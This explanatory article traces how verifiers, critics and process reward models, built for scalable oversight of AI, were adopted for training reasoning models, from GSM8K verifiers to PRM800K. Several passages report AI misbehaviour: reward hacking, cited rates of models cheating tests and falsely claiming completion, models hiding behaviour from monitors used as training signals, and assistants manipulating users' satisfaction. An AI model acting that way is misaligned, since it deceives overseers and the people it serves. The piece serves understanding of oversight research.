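# How Verifiers, Critics and Process Rewards Built for AI Oversight Became Tools for Training Reasoning Models

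## What verifiers, critics and process rewards are, and why safety researchers built them

Verifiers, critics and process rewards are tools for checking the work of AI systems. A verifier checks whether an answer is right. It may be a fixed rule that compares the answer with a key, a program such as a suite of software tests, or a trained model, called a learned verifier. A critic is a model that describes an answer's flaws in words. A process reward is a score for each step of the reasoning, rather than one score for the result. The model that writes the answers being checked is called the generator.

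AI safety researchers worked on all three because they expected AI systems to take on work that people could not judge unaided. The same tools also make models perform better. A system that writes many answers and returns the one its verifier ranks highest, a method called best-of-n, usually gets more questions right than a system that writes one. A verifier's score can also serve as the reward in training. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, relied mainly on such rewards to train DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to train o1, its first model of this kind. How much these models owe to oversight research is disputed.

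### Sampling answers and rewarding them

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the question and the text so far, then draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get a right answer on one attempt and a wrong answer on the next. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely token, so its answers to the same question come out alike. At higher temperatures the answers vary, which is useful to researchers collecting many candidate answers.

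A reward model is a trained model that reads a question and an answer and returns a number. In the most common design, described in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), people compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and training adjusts the reward model so that the picked answer scores higher. If two answers score r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person would prefer the first is modeled as 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), so equal scores mean a 50% chance and a two-point lead means 88%. Developers can also train reward models on right-or-wrong labels. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from labels on the final answer, and a process reward model (PRM) learns from labels on each step.

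Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error against a reward. Lambert's simplest example is a thermostat that earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. At first it switches the heater on and off at random, but over many rounds it learns to heat a cold room because doing so earned points. For a language model, a round is one question and one complete answer, and the whole answer usually gets a single score. Training then makes the token choices in high-scoring answers more likely and those in low-scoring answers less likely.

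A reward model gives a score without an explanation, and the generator gets better at whatever the score measures. If the reward model has picked up a preference for long answers, a known fault, the generator learns to write long answers. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high reward without doing what the designers meant the reward to measure.

### Work that people cannot judge

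All of this assumes that somebody can tell a good answer from a bad one. Safety researchers call the problem of keeping that true "scalable oversight". The focus of its definition has shifted from overseers' limited time to their limited ability. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Amodei and colleagues in 2016 meant using a limited amount of human oversight effectively in training, while Bowman and colleagues in 2022 meant overseeing AI that may be better than its overseers at most of what a task requires.

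*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) gives two examples of work that is hard for people to grade. The first is a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. A person grading the move cannot tell whether it is brilliant or a blunder. The second is a legal contract several thousand pages long. An expert lawyer could in principle check it against the client's wishes, but doing so for even one training example would cost far too much.

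A model trained on human ratings will be rewarded for flaws that its raters cannot see. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) warned that such a model might learn to give answers that look good to the evaluator but are wrong in ways that exploit human biases. The danger is greatest on tasks with no clear standard for judging answers. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies. Human judgement is systematically flawed on some fuzzy tasks, and they argue that training on human approval in those cases concentrates a model's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

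Bowkis and colleagues also collected signs of misbehavior in models of the time. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished in 29% of samples. The researchers grant that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, but they worry about harder tasks to come.

The usual proposal is to let AI systems help with the checking. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) groups debate, recursive reward modelling, prover-verifier games and process supervision as schemes of this kind. In debate, two models argue before a human judge and each tries to expose the other's errors. In recursive reward modelling, people train helper models on easier tasks, then use them to evaluate harder ones. Process supervision rewards individual reasoning steps. According to *Comprehension Audits*, as of October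 2026 there was no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such a protocol in production.

### The gap between producing and checking

These schemes depend on checking work being easier than producing it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research plan written mostly at DeepMind, explicitly assumes that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour.

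Sudoku shows why one might believe that checking an answer can be easier than finding it. A puzzle with 30 cells filled in leaves 51 blanks, and a solver who tried digits blindly would face 9^51 combinations, more than 10^48. A child can check a finished grid by confirming that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes holds the digits 1 to 9. Noam Brown, one of the researchers behind o1, used this example in an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* and called the difference a "generator verifier gap". He contrasted it with naming the capital of Bhutan, since someone who does not know the capital cannot recognise it either, and two years of thinking will not help.

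Leike and colleagues had already noted that the assumption fails for yes-or-no questions. The user can inspect only the answer, so judging it is as hard as producing it. They thought judging would become the easier task again if the user also asked for an explanation, because explanations are usually easier to evaluate than to produce. That is one reason so much of this work concerns written reasoning. The contract falls between the Sudoku and Bhutan examples. Checking it may well be easier than drafting it but still too hard for the person in charge. Shah and colleagues suggest that a second model could point to a few suspect lines, which a lawyer could judge quickly.

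### One checker, two uses

A checker that works helps people decide whether to trust a system's answers. It also makes the system stronger, because developers can use it to select among those answers or to reward the system in training. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI saw both benefits when they trained models to criticise summaries of texts, with the stated purpose of improving oversight. People who read the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone, and the gain was similar when the summaries had been written to mislead. The larger models could also use their own critiques to write better summaries, while small ones showed no improvement.

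Safety researchers expected this and considered it an advantage. Leike and colleagues reasoned that if evaluating work is easier than producing it, users can train agents to do tasks the users could not do themselves. They also wanted aligned agents to match unaligned agents in cost and performance, so that nobody would have a reason to build unaligned ones.

The two uses can conflict, however. Shah and colleagues advise caution about using a monitor, a system that checks for bad behaviour, as a training signal, because the model may learn to hide the behaviour instead of dropping it. The score would then improve, but the monitor would no longer detect much.

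### How good a verifier has to be

The arithmetic of selection shows what a verifier adds and where it stops helping. Suppose that a generator solves a certain kind of problem 20% of the time. The chance that 16 independent tries all fail is 0.8^16, about 3%, so 97% of the time at least one of them is right. Researchers call this figure coverage. Somebody still has to find the right try, so let a verifier accept 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Compare that generator with one that faces harder problems and is right only 1% of the time, over 1,000 tries each:

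| | Generator right 20% of the time | Generator right 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 200 | 10 |
| Right answers accepted | 180 | 9 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 80 | 99 |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 69% | 8% |

Both columns use the same verifier and differ only in the share of wrong answers. You can get the same result by multiplying the odds that a try is right by the ratio of the verifier's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, which is nine here. Odds of 1 to 4 become 9 to 4, and odds of 1 to 99 become 1 to 11.

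When a system picks at random among the accepted answers, more tries cannot raise its chance of returning a right one above the share of accepted answers that are right, shown in the last row. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the exact chance, which is that share times 1 − (1 − s)^N, where N is the number of tries and s is the fraction of all tries that the verifier accepts. For the 20% generator, s is 0.26, and the formula gives 48% at four tries, 63% at eight and 69% at sixteen, after which more tries add almost nothing. The 1% generator reaches 97% coverage after about 350 tries but still returns a right answer only 8% of the time. To raise that to 69%, the verifier would have to accept 0.4% of wrong answers instead of 10%, which is why hard problems need precise verifiers. A system that returns the top-scoring answer avoids this limit but has another, set by how often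 the very highest scores go to right answers.

In training with the 1% generator, 99 of every 108 rewarded answers would be wrong. If one kind of wrong answer is rewarded every time, the model learns to produce it.

A model's repeated tries help less than independent tries would. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, solves the average problem in a 128-problem sample from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time. If it had that chance on every problem, ten independent tries would solve 96% of them. Using the measured success rate on each problem, Iyengar calculates 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128. Verifiers also miss the same errors. On a related test, a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of eight AI judges. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports a case close to the worked example, with 16 tries per problem and 24%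 accuracy on a single try. On 186 problems that the model missed when it always took the likeliest token, the 16 tries included the right answer 79% of the time, but the methods for picking an answer found only some of those right answers.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) shows how much a reliable verifier matters. On MATH, going from 100 tries to 10,000 raised a small Llama model's coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, from 82.9% to 98.4%. When majority voting or a reward model had to pick one answer, accuracy rose from 40.5% to 41.4% at best. On a set of real software bugs, where tests can check each repair, another model solved 15.9% with one try and 56% with 250. Those tests came with the benchmark, though, and a programmer with a new bug may have none.

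### What would count as a contribution

A checker precise enough for people to trust on hard problems is therefore also what a developer needs to make a model better at them. Safety and capabilities researchers both wanted such a checker, which leaves open who supplied it. The question is whether the oversight motive produced anything that capabilities researchers lacked and would not have found soon anyway. The relevant evidence includes authors' stated motives, independent or earlier versions of the same tool, and the tools that developers actually used in training.

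Researchers gave different motives for this work. Leike and colleagues wrote about making agents follow their users' intentions, and Saunders and colleagues about supervising work that people find hard to evaluate. But when Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced a learned verifier for school mathematics at OpenAI, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, they did so "to increase performance". Stated motives are weak evidence on their own, because a motive is easy to state and people often have several. They can show that a tool had a purpose besides safety, but not what would have happened without the safety researchers.

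Independent versions are better evidence about that. Cobbe and colleagues credit Nichols and colleagues, who in 2020 had a model write many continuations of a story and rank them with a signal learned from human preferences. They also describe concurrent work by Shen and colleagues, who trained one model both to generate and to rank solutions to mathematical word problems. If two teams build the same tool in the same year, it would have arrived at most months later without one of them. The inference is weaker when the earlier version was small or little noticed, since somebody still had to pay for the data and show that the method worked at scale.

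The most direct evidence comes from how a model was trained, because a tool that no developer used cannot have raised a model's reward or picked its answers, though its makers may still have learned something from it. Hunter Lightman, lead author of OpenAI's best-known paper on process supervision, later worked on o1. DeepSeek published its training recipe for R1, but OpenAI has disclosed less about o1. When Sequoia's interviewers asked how o1 works, OpenAI researcher Ilge Akkaya said the models "are trained with RL to be able to think", but did not say what supplied the reward.

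## Verifiers trained on final answers, and picking the best of many attempts

Much of the later work on reward models for reasoning built on the verifier that Cobbe and colleagues trained at OpenAI in 2021. They tested it on GSM8K, a benchmark they created with 8,500 arithmetic word problems, 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. In a typical problem, the solver works out how many cans of soda are left after Tina buys three 12-packs for a party and her guests drink different numbers of cans. Freelancers wrote the problems and their solutions in ordinary sentences. Each problem takes two to eight steps, and a bright middle school student should be able to solve them all.

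The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model at the time, had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). After fine-tuning, or further training on the solved examples, it got about 35% of the test problems right. Extrapolating from smaller versions, Cobbe and colleagues estimated that a model would need 10^16 parameters, some 57,000 times as many, to reach 80%. They attributed the difficulty partly to the model's inability to take back a mistake, which means an early error spoils the rest of the solution.

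They therefore looked for methods "with more favorable scaling laws", meaning methods whose results improve faster as models and datasets grow. Their method relied on almost the same assumption as Leike and colleagues' plan, that checking work is easier than producing it, but its purpose was to raise scores in mathematics.

### The recipe

The method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a generator on the training problems and their written solutions, going through the set only twice.
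2. Sample 100 solutions to each training problem and label each one right or wrong by comparing its final number with the answer key.
3. Train a second model on these 750,000 labelled solutions, in a single pass, to estimate the probability that a solution is right.
4. For a new problem, sample 100 solutions and return the one with the highest score.

The generator's training stops after two passes over the data so that the verifier has varied solutions to choose from. With more training, a 6-billion-parameter generator's single best guess kept improving, but the chance that at least one of 100 guesses was right peaked within the first few passes and then dropped sharply, because the model had become overconfident and no longer produced different solutions.

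Nobody has to read the 750,000 solutions to label them. A few of the labels are wrong, because a solution can reach the right number through bad reasoning and still count as correct. A verifier trained this way is called an outcome reward model. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, and then Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, later had people label each step instead.

With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator and a verifier of the same size did slightly better than the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model, about the same gain as making the model 30 times larger. The largest model reached 55% with a verifier of its own size. Verifiers did not help on small training sets, probably because they memorized the answers to those few problems instead of learning what sound reasoning looks like.

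### What the verifier picked up on

Cobbe and colleagues compared a verifier that gives one score at the end of a solution with one that gives a score after every token. Both were trained on whether the final answer was correct, so every token in a solution with a correct answer was labelled good. The token-level verifier learned more slowly but ended up performing better, while the solution-level verifier soon began to memorise its training data. When the researchers added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to discourage memorising, the solution-level verifier almost caught up. Scoring every token seems to have helped mainly by making memorising harder.

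Token-level scores also show where a verifier's estimate changes. In one hand-picked example, a solution starts well, then gives a total of $64 where the sum is $88, and the score drops sharply. In another, a solution reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning and gets a low score, although it would have been labeled correct in training. The verifier had learned something about reasoning that was not directly in its labels. It also made mistakes, such as giving a high score to a solution that took $400 off the price of the wrong jewel.

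The researchers list this visibility as a benefit, which is the closest they come to addressing oversight. They give no safety motive and do not discuss supervising systems that people cannot judge.

One of their results does bear on that problem. They varied the sizes of the generator and verifier separately and found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. This may offer some hope that weaker systems can check stronger ones, but the researchers suspected that the verifier was often using "relatively coarse heuristics" to sort one generator's solutions instead of checking them thoroughly. Such heuristics might well fail on a generator that makes different mistakes.

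### Why more attempts can hurt

Sampling more solutions for the verifier to choose from raised accuracy up to about 400 solutions per problem for the 6-billion-parameter models, and after that accuracy fell. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the drop to "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". These solutions arise by chance, and a larger sample is more likely to contain a rare wrong solution that scores higher than every right one.

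Suppose that one try in 100 is right, one in 1,000 is wrong but scores higher than any right solution, and the rest are wrong and score lower than any right solution. The system then succeeds if its n tries include at least one right solution and no high-scoring wrong solution, which has probability 0.999^n − 0.989^n.

| Solutions sampled | Chance that at least one is right | Chance that the top-scoring one is right |
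|---|---|---|
| 25 | 22% | 22% |
| 100 | 63% | 57% |
| 240 | 91% | 72% |
| 400 | 98% | 66% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 37% |
| 3,200 | almost 100% | 4% |

These invented numbers illustrate how a verifier that is right nearly all the time can still pick a wrong answer from many attempts. By 240 tries, most of the benefit of trying more is gone, but this risk keeps growing. Training a generator against a fixed verifier carries a similar risk.

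Cobbe and colleagues partly remedied this by letting several top-ranked solutions vote on the final answer, so that a single misleading solution loses unless others share its answer. Letting the top three to five vote worked best with 100 samples, and letting about 30 vote worked best with 3,200.

### Reranking before 2021

Using a second model to reorder a first model's output was already at least two decades old. The idea came from work on parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences. In *Discriminative Reranking for Natural Language Parsing*, which Collins published in 2000, a parser proposes several structures with a probability for each, and another model reorders them using evidence that would be awkward to build into the parser.

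*Coarse-to-fine n-best parsing and MaxEnt discriminative reranking* (Charniak and Johnson, 2005) reranked up to 50 of a parser's most likely structures for each sentence. The parser's first choice scored 89.7 out of 100 for agreement with a standard set of analysed sentences, and always choosing the best candidate would have scored 96.8. The reranker weighed over a million features, such as how often "pizza" depends on "eat", and scored 91.0, achieving less than a fifth of the possible gain. Brown and colleagues later measured a similar gap between selected and best available answers in mathematics.

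Machine translation was harder because a sentence has many good translations. In *Discriminative Reranking for Machine Translation*, Shen, Sarkar and Och (2004) trained rerankers on lists of 1,000 candidate English translations of each Chinese sentence. One of their methods learned only to separate the better part of each list from the worse part, without deciding which translation was best. An earlier team had used reranking to raise a score measuring overlap with human translations from 31.6% to 32.9%.

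Nichols, Gao and Gomez (2020), in *Collaborative Storytelling with Large-scale Neural Language Models*, applied the method to GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. They were building a game, which they hoped to put into companion robots, where a person and a program take turns adding lines to a story. The ranker learned from choices people made while writing stories with the system. Judges found 39.8% of the unranked continuations acceptable and 62% of those the ranker chose. The team preferred ranking to a larger generator partly because a larger one would need much more memory, so they too wanted to improve output with fewer computing resources. Cobbe and colleagues thank Leo Gao, one of the storytelling paper's two lead authors, for feedback.

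The method closest to OpenAI's verifier was *Generate & Rank*, which Shen, Yin and colleagues at Peking University and the Chinese technology company Huawei published a month earlier, in September 2021. Their generator wrote ten candidate formulas for each problem, and a ranker learned which ones gave the right result. They also made harder cases for the ranker by swapping, deleting or changing parts of correct formulas. On a set of Chinese word problems, accuracy rose from 80.8% for a generator trained alone to 85.4%, against a previous best of 78.4%. Almost all of that gain came on longer problems. Accuracy rose from 41.2% to 58.8% on problems needing five operations, but only from 90.2% to 90.8% on those needing one.

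A verifier trained on final answers already existed when OpenAI published its own, and the earlier one wasn't built for oversight either. Cobbe and colleagues added larger models, a good public benchmark and solutions in ordinary language instead of bare formulas. They also showed that extra data helped verifiers more than it helped fine-tuning. These additions probably explain why later researchers started from their version, but they are differences of scale and evidence, and other teams were already close behind.

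### Choosing without a learned verifier

Programming contest problems usually come with a few example inputs and their correct outputs, which serve as a ready-made verifier. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind used these examples in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*. Their system wrote up to a million programs per problem and discarded the roughly 99% that failed the examples. Thousands could remain, but the system could submit only ten.

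To choose among the surviving programs, the team had another model write extra test inputs, for which the correct outputs were neither known nor needed. They ran the programs on these inputs, grouped those that behaved alike and submitted one program from each of the ten largest groups. They chose the largest groups because correct programs tend to agree, while wrong ones fail in many different ways. On held-out problems the largest model solved 21.0% with 1,000 samples and 34.2% with a million, and each further rise in the solve rate took several times as many samples as the last. In simulated contests the system placed near the middle of the field.

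Wang, Wei and colleagues at Google (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 chains of thought and returned the most common final answer. This method needs no verifier, labels or extra training. It raised the GSM8K score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 56.5% to 74.4%, and that of a version of GPT-3 trained on code from 60.1% to 78.0%. The previous best was 55%, which OpenAI had reached with a trained verifier. The results show that much of the gain from multiple samples was available without a verifier, but not that voting is better than verifying, because the generators differed.

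Voting works when the right answer is the most common one, even if the model is usually wrong. If 30% of the tries are right and the rest are spread over dozens of different numbers, voting picks the right answer. If the model keeps making the same mistake, voting picks the mistake. Weak models also gain little. For example, the accuracy of a 20-billion-parameter model rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%. Voting needs answers that can match exactly, so it suits arithmetic problems better than essays.

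Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to that solution. This barely changed the results, because the model assigned about the same probability to right and wrong solutions. That helps explain why earlier researchers had trained a separate verifier.

### The gain measured in training compute

A rise of 20 points on one benchmark is hard to compare with a rise of 10 on another. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with computation C reaches a certain score with some improvement added, and a model without the improvement would need an estimated C′ of training computation to reach the same score. The gain is C′ divided by C.

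They estimated it at more than 26 for the outcome verifier, based on the same comparison between the 6-billion and 175-billion-parameter models that Cobbe and colleagues had described as a 30-fold increase in size. Training the verifier took about 0.05% of the computation used to train the original model. Running it took about 200 times as much computation as generating a single answer, because the system has to write 100 solutions and then score them.

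Davidson and colleagues estimated that the process verifier of Lightman and colleagues gave a further gain over an outcome verifier equivalent to about eight times the training compute. The estimate is rough. Step labels added about 8 percentage points, while moving to a model with roughly 200 times the training compute added 20, so they calculated 200^(8/20), which is about eight. The extra computation was tiny, but people had to supply 800,000 step labels, which would take more than 1,100 hours even at five seconds each.

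They also list a gain of about six under AlphaCode's sample selection, which is misleading because most of the improvements they counted changed how the model was trained. Adding the grouping step to the small test model lowered its solve rate from 12.4% to 12.2%, though it raised the largest model's from 31.8% to 34.2% with a million samples.

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the unit can exaggerate a method's value. If extra training compute hardly improves a score, any method that does improve it will appear to be worth an enormous amount of compute. They did not believe one of their own estimates, 1.2 million for cleaner training data combined with majority voting. Fine-tuned GPT-3 models improved slowly with size on GSM8K, so the figure of 26 is probably due partly to a weak baseline. PaLM took about eight times as much computation to train as the largest GPT-3, measured as parameters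 times training tokens. With worked examples in its prompt and no verifier, it scored 56.5% on a single answer, about the same as GPT-3 with a verifier. The two models differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that a verifier at that size was worth closer to eight times the training compute than 26.

Davidson and colleagues called majority voting and best-of-n "obvious techniques" and thought they might be one-time gains. Hindsight makes techniques look more obvious, but the history of reranking supports calling these two obvious.

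The GSM8K scores are now outdated, but the method is still in use. In 2026 researchers were sampling many answers to harder questions, such as the problems in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, and choosing among the answers was still the weak point. The final-answer check, which Cobbe and colleagues used only to label solutions, also came to be used as a direct reward for training the generator.

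## Rewarding each reasoning step: from GSM8K to PRM800K

Final-answer labels like those Cobbe and colleagues used mark some solutions as correct even though their reasoning is wrong. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind give an example in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). Their model had to work out how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It calculated six masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and doubled the six to get the correct answer, 12. Labels on each step would mark that statement as an error.

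### What annotators mark and how step scores combine

The generator writes its solutions one step per line. In DeepMind's study, annotators read each solution alongside the problem and a reference solution and looked for the first major mistake, meaning a step that states something false or that must be undone to reach the right answer. The researchers then labelled every step before the mistake correct, and that step and all later ones incorrect. Each label therefore records whether the solution is sound up to that point, and the reward model learns to predict the label at the end of each step.

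Labeling steps only up to the first error avoids disputes about later ones, such as whether correctly halving a wrongly added bill counts as a correct step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, an OpenAI study first released in May 2023, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) also stopped at the first error, to limit annotators' work and to keep the comparison with outcome labels simple and fair. Without an answer key, annotators have to find a mistake to decide that a solution is wrong, so marking the first one takes little extra work. Both kinds of label give the same information about a correct solution, and for a wrong one the process label adds only the location of the first error.

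To rank solutions, a system has to combine the step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, which gives the model's estimate of the probability that every step is correct. Steps scored 0.99, 0.98 and 0.40 give 0.39, so one doubtful step is enough to push a solution down the list. Multiplying also penalizes long solutions slightly. Five steps at 0.98 give 0.90, and twenty give 0.67. Ranking by the lowest step score would avoid that, but the choice made little difference in tests reported in an appendix to the 2023 preprint of *Let's Verify Step by Step*.

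### Step labels without annotators

Li, Lin and colleagues (2022), at Microsoft and Peking University, had trained a step-level verifier five months before DeepMind's paper. They described it in *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier*, and their aim was to raise scores on reasoning benchmarks, not to improve oversight. They had no step labels, so they made them automatically by comparing intermediate results. Suppose the sampled solutions that reach the right answer calculate 7, then 9, then 18. A solution that calculates 7, then 9, then 8 gets good labels for its first two steps and a bad one for the third, because no successful solution passed through 8. Any later steps get bad labels too. For tasks without numbers, an existing language model judged whether two steps meant the same thing.

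Their system scored 82.3% on GSM8K with code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, compared with 76.7% for plain majority voting over as many samples. Varying the worked examples in the prompt raised the voting score to 80.0%, and weighting each vote by a verifier trained on final answers raised it to 82.3%. Adding the step labels lowered it to 81.5%, though with two weaker generators they added 0.3 and 1.3 points. The labels did affect the reasoning itself. When students read some of the correct solutions, they found superfluous steps in 31% of those chosen by the ordinary verifier and 20% of those chosen by the one trained with step labels.

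Li and colleagues also mention in passing that step scores help a reader see where a solution starts to go wrong, which is the benefit safety researchers were after.

### DeepMind's comparison

Uesato and colleagues began with the errors that checking the final answer misses. A tutoring program can discard every solution with a wrong final number, but it has no simple way to find bad explanations that end with the right one. The team also drew on arguments from AI safety, including a blog post titled "Supervise process, not outcomes", that a system rewarded only for results may find strategies that people cannot understand, or may tamper with the way those results are measured. They give the example of an assistant rewarded for its users' overall satisfaction, which might steer users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action by itself, a later change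 in their preferences does not raise the reward for the action that caused it.

To compare the approaches, the team trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K in several ways. The most process-based way was to fine-tune it on the human-written solutions, so that it imitated their steps. In the most outcome-based way, the model started with only five worked examples in its prompt. It wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, the team fine-tuned it on those with the right final number, and they repeated this for up to five rounds. Other versions replaced the answer check with a reward model. An outcome reward model picked the best of 96 whole solutions, while a process reward model picked the best of 96 candidates for each step in turn until the solution was finished.

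At test time every version wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose one. The team measured how often the final answer was wrong. Annotators also read 200 solutions from each version that had reached the right answer, to find how many contained a wrong step.

| Starting point | Reward in training | Choice among 96 answers | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
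|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | Final answer | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | None | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Five examples | Final answer | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | None | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | None | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Five examples | Outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
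| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Imitating human solutions and training on results alone produced similar final-answer error rates, 22.3% and 23.5%. Training on results needed much less label text, because a final answer is one to four tokens long and a written solution runs to hundreds.

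Even the best model trained directly on final answers, without human solutions to imitate, had a wrong reasoning step in 12.4% of its right answers, compared with 3.8% for the model trained on process rewards. These figures are noisy. Two annotators read each solution, and the rates fall to 2.1% and 0.5% if both had to find an error, or rise to 22.8% and 7.1% if one was enough. Human solutions also seem to explain much of the improvement that might be credited to the step labels. A model that imitated them first, then trained on final answers and used an outcome reward model to choose its answers, had a wrong step in 3.7% of its right answers.

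The 5.5% is the most surprising number in the table, because that model was given no step labels and no human-written steps except the five examples in its prompt. Its reward came from a model trained only on whether final answers were right, yet this removed more than half of the faulty reasoning. Uesato and colleagues found a likely reason. Averaged over all steps, the outcome reward model's scores matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Recognising a sound step is probably easier for a network than working out the final answer internally, so it learns to do that instead. Cobbe and colleagues' verifier had behaved similarly when it gave a low score to a right answer reached by faulty reasoning.

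DeepMind trained its process reward model on only 1,560 solutions with 9,856 human step labels. Because the set was so small, the team started from the finished outcome reward model, which makes it less surprising that the two models performed alike. When the team used Li and colleagues' automatic labels instead, 15.9% of final answers were wrong, a worse result than with the human labels.

Good labels were hard to get even for school arithmetic. Only 21 of 91 candidate annotators passed a test that required finding the first mistake in three out of four solutions, and the researchers later discarded the work of four of the 21. Annotators agreed on the first mistake 92% of the time in the training data. On the test solutions with correct answers, they agreed 87% of the time on whether the reasoning was sound, but much of that agreement would arise by chance because most of these solutions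 were sound. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was only 0.34. Annotators had the most trouble agreeing on flawed reasoning that led to correct answers, the kind of error the study aimed to catch.

### What the 2022 results anticipated

The DeepMind study's results matched only part of what came later. They showed that checking final answers is enough to train a model to be accurate at mathematics, with a fraction of the labelling, but that the model can reach right answers through faulty steps. DeepSeek later rejected process rewards for R1, and the readability of the reasoning in models trained on checked results became a safety concern. But the study's results did not suggest that laboratories should drop learned reward models from training. Training with a learned reward model produced fewer errors than training on final-answer checks under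 every method of choosing the answer. When the model gave its single most likely answer, for instance, the error was 31.5% with an outcome reward model and 36.4% with the answer check.

Uesato and colleagues doubted that mathematics was typical. A wrong step in a mathematical problem usually spoils the final answer, so rewarding correct answers also rewards sound steps. In other tasks, bad behaviour can improve the measured result, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied. Their rule of thumb was to reward outcomes where a reliable and complete measure exists and to reward the process otherwise. Outcome rewards suit computer chip layouts, because engineers can measure power use and area, while judging each design decision would take detailed expertise. Process rewards suit summaries of whole books, because a person can check the summary of one passage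 far more easily than the summary of the book.

### Building PRM800K

OpenAI's team repeated the comparison with a stronger model, far more human feedback and harder problems. They used the MATH benchmark, on which the best system scored 6.9% when the benchmark was released and 50.3% before GPT-4, according to Lightman's (2023) talk *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*. All their large models came from the base version of GPT-4, which had been trained only to predict text, with no training on human preferences.

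The team first trained these models further on MathMix, a collection of about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text. According to the *Let's Verify Step by Step* preprint, about 500 million of those tokens were data on grading critiques. OpenAI's research on critics would have produced this kind of data, and if the data came from there, oversight work contributed to the result in a second way. However, its origin is undocumented, and the team left the critique data out when training the smaller models used for controlled comparisons.

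Annotators then read solutions to MATH problems and marked each step positive, negative or neutral. Neutral covered steps that were subtly misleading, or technically valid but a poor idea. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, about 80 times as many labels as DeepMind had. To get that many problems, the team moved 4,500 of MATH's test problems into the training data and kept the other 500 for testing.

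The team mostly showed annotators "convincing wrong-answer solutions", which had a wrong final number but a high score from the current process reward model. Solutions with obvious mistakes would have wasted the annotators' time, because the reward model could already spot them. In a convincing wrong solution, the reward model must have overrated at least one step, and the annotator's labels would show which. Finding these solutions requires an answer key, so outcome labels were guiding the collection of process labels. Without an answer key, the method would need another way to find solutions that fool the model.

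Human labels were too expensive for the team to measure directly what this selection saved, so they simulated it. The large process reward model labelled solutions in place of the human annotators, to train small models whose pretraining had used roughly 200 times less computation. Choosing convincing solutions made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing at random. Retraining the selecting model between rounds, as the team had done in the real collection, was unstable in the simulation and brought no further gain.

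### Step labels against final answers on harder problems

For the main test, the generator wrote 1,860 solutions to each of the 500 problems and a reward model chose one. The process reward model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems and the outcome reward model for 72.4%, while a simple majority vote was right on 69.6%. The process reward model's lead grew as it had more solutions to choose from, which suggests that it gave high scores to fewer wrong solutions.

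The team also tried the same reward models on recent American school exams, with 100 solutions to each question:

| Exam | Questions | Outcome reward model | Process reward model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
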